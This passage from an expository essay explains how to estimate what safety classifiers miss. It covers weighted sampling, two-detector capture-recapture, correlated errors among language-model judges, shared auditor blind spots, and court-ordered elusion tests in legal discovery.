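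With the best weight and a very large number of model labels, the saving for rare content has a simple form:

share of expert labels still needed ≈ 1 − recall × precision

Recall and precision here describe the model's performance on the documents that the classifier passed. A model with 80% recall and 50% precision would reduce the number of expert labels by 40%. A model that also overlooks transcripts and finds only 10% of the misses would reduce it by at most 10%, although the estimate would still be correct on average.

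Strata, weights and prediction-powered inference all require every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Silcock and Löwe point out that selecting documents with a keyword search breaks this condition, because documents without the keywords can't be selected. User complaints and examples found by testers break it too, since nobody knows how likely each error was to be found. Such examples can still show what kinds of content the classifier misses.

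### Estimating the total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. A team can use the same method with two detectors:

estimated total = (harmful items the first found × harmful items the second found) / harmful items both found

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies this formula to a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search based on meaning flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 91 relevant markets, and a version that corrects for small numbers gives about the same, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. The two searches found 75 different markets between them, so they probably missed about 16.

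The method assumes that items found by one detector are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. In the running example, the classifier finds 95% of familiar harmful documents but only 10% of transcripts, for a total of 73,750 of the 100,000 harmful documents. The table shows the results for three different second detectors, assuming that people confirm every find and that the detectors' errors are otherwise unrelated.

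| Second detector | It finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of all kinds | 80,000 | 59,000 | 100,000 | 73.75% |
| Finds 80% of familiar kinds and 10% of transcripts | 62,500 | 57,250 | 80,500 | 91.6% |
| Finds 80% of familiar kinds and no transcripts | 60,000 | 57,000 | 77,600 | 95% |

If the second detector finds no transcripts, the method estimates recall at 95%, the same misleading figure as the test on held-back documents. The second detector should be equally likely to find every kind of content, but it doesn't need high recall.

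Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who enter cases in one database often report the same cases to the others, which makes the estimated number of cases too low. Checking whether two sources are independent requires at least a third source, and the review found only one study that used three databases.

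One solution is to use a random sample with a known sampling rate as the second source, as in the design that *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) extends. Every case has the same chance of being sampled, so the classifier's blind spots can't bias the estimate. But the team still has to pay for a random audit.

### Is a second model an independent check?

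Using a language model as the second detector is much cheaper, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

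*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend across 130 models. It also finds that models used as graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

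More recent work has measured how much information a panel of models provides. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent models:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 people, who themselves disagreed on many items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, and when they all agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

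The correlation can be higher among the strongest models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies where one was labelled as better. Each model was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

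Wrong reference labels could explain some of the correlation between models' errors, because models that judge an item correctly will all seem to make the same error if its label is wrong. If three models each made independent errors on 5% of items, and 3% of the labels were wrong, their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested weaker models, which made far more errors of their own.

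Errors by leading models and small open models were almost uncorrelated on the general dataset (0.07). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a panel of both kinds was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the three leading models. A weaker model may therefore be more useful as a second detector than another leading one, if it can recognise the content at all. None of these studies tested models on rare harmful documents, so a team would need to measure the correlation on its own material.

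### When the auditors share the mistake

Human auditors can share a blind spot too. Suppose the original experts regard all lecture transcripts as harmless teaching material, and the same experts audit 59,000 passed documents. The sample contains about 16 harmful documents, but the experts recognise only about two. They also count as false alarms the transcripts that the classifier correctly flagged. By their standard there are 75,000 harmful documents and the classifier found 71,250 of them, so the audit confirms a recall of 95%, and a larger sample would only make them more confident in that figure.

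Outside reviewers can help if they know something the original labellers did not. BSR, for example, partly blamed the weakness of Meta's Arabic classifiers on reviewers who lacked knowledge of the Palestinian dialect. But outside reviewers can still share the company's assumptions or work from the same biased sample. Having activists label tweets from an existing keyword search did not eliminate the difference in how often classifiers flagged Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets.

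A team can learn more from outside reviewers if some of them judge the documents before seeing the team's written definition. For biology, the team might ask whether a document would help someone cause an outbreak, then compare the answers with the official labels. If the reviewers repeatedly call lecture transcripts dangerous and the labels don't, the definition may be faulty.

Affected users may know the context better than any outside expert. In Chance and Chang's study, members of the targeted groups judged reclaimed slurs, and the models' outputs barely agreed with their judgments. In biology, harmless requests that Anthropic's classifier blocked helped show how broad its rules were. Both examples are mainly about false alarms.

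Appeals have the same limitation. The Oversight Board case about breast cancer symptoms exposed a mistaken removal, but nobody appeals when a harmful post stays up. When a filter removes a web page from training data, the page's author probably never finds out. On a public platform, reports from other users can reveal harmful posts that the classifier missed, but only the kinds that people notice and bother to report.

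The evidence for these remedies comes mostly from individual cases, so it can't show which remedy finds the most errors for the same effort. Outside experts seem the best choice for misses in technical subjects, and affected users for misread language, but both should judge a random sample as well as the cases people complain about. Random audits also do not cover content designed to pass a screen.

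### What courts require and laboratories publish

In large US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, often after using software to find them in a very large collection. The other side has a strong interest in knowing what the software missed. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021), the defendants proposed discussing further searches if the other side reasonably believed that certain categories of document were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the rejected documents, which would not require them to guess what was missing.

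Lawyers call such a sample an elusion test. In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, describes the test as increasingly popular because measuring recall directly takes so much work when relevant documents are rare. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If only 0.1% of documents are relevant, people would have to read about 385,000 to find that many.

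A federal court in Illinois set out a full procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018):

1. Draw 500 random documents from those that the review found relevant, 500 from those that people read and rejected, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded.
2. Mix them together and have an expert on the case judge each one without knowing its group or any earlier verdict.
3. Estimate the number of relevant documents in each group and calculate recall.
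4. Give the other side the results, with copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, unless they are legally privileged.

Suppose the groups contain 100,000, 50,000 and 850,000 documents, and the expert finds 450, 10 and 20 relevant documents in the samples. The estimates are 90,000 relevant documents found, 1,000 wrongly rejected by people and 8,500 excluded by the software, so recall is 90,000 / 99,500, or about 90%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion test alone can overestimate recall, which is why it matters to sample the documents that people rejected.

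The court treated a recall of 70–80% as consistent with a good review, but it also wanted the parties to consider whether the missed documents were new and important. Safety teams could do the same, because one missed document that explains a new method may matter more than 50 near-copies of a familiar document.

The procedure still has gaps. It assumes that any earlier keyword search was adequate, so documents removed by that search can't be selected. The expert may have worked on the original review. The other side receives only the documents that the expert calls relevant, so it can't check whether the expert's definition is too narrow. The sample is also too small for very rare content. In the running example with missing transcripts, 2,000 draws from the passed documents would have a 59% chance of including nothing harmful.

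AI developers have published much less about what their filters miss. Chen and colleagues read only flagged documents, and Anthropic gave no detection rate on real traffic for its nuclear classifier. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta sample its automated removals, but those samples would reveal only false alarms.

OpenAI came closer in 2022, when it labelled about 6,000 random samples as a comparison for active learning. Roughly 200 of them contained undesired content. If OpenAI had used these samples to test the actively trained classifier, it could have estimated the classifier's overall recall to within about seven percentage points. But at the rate OpenAI found, the samples would have included only about two hateful threats, too few to be of much use for that category.
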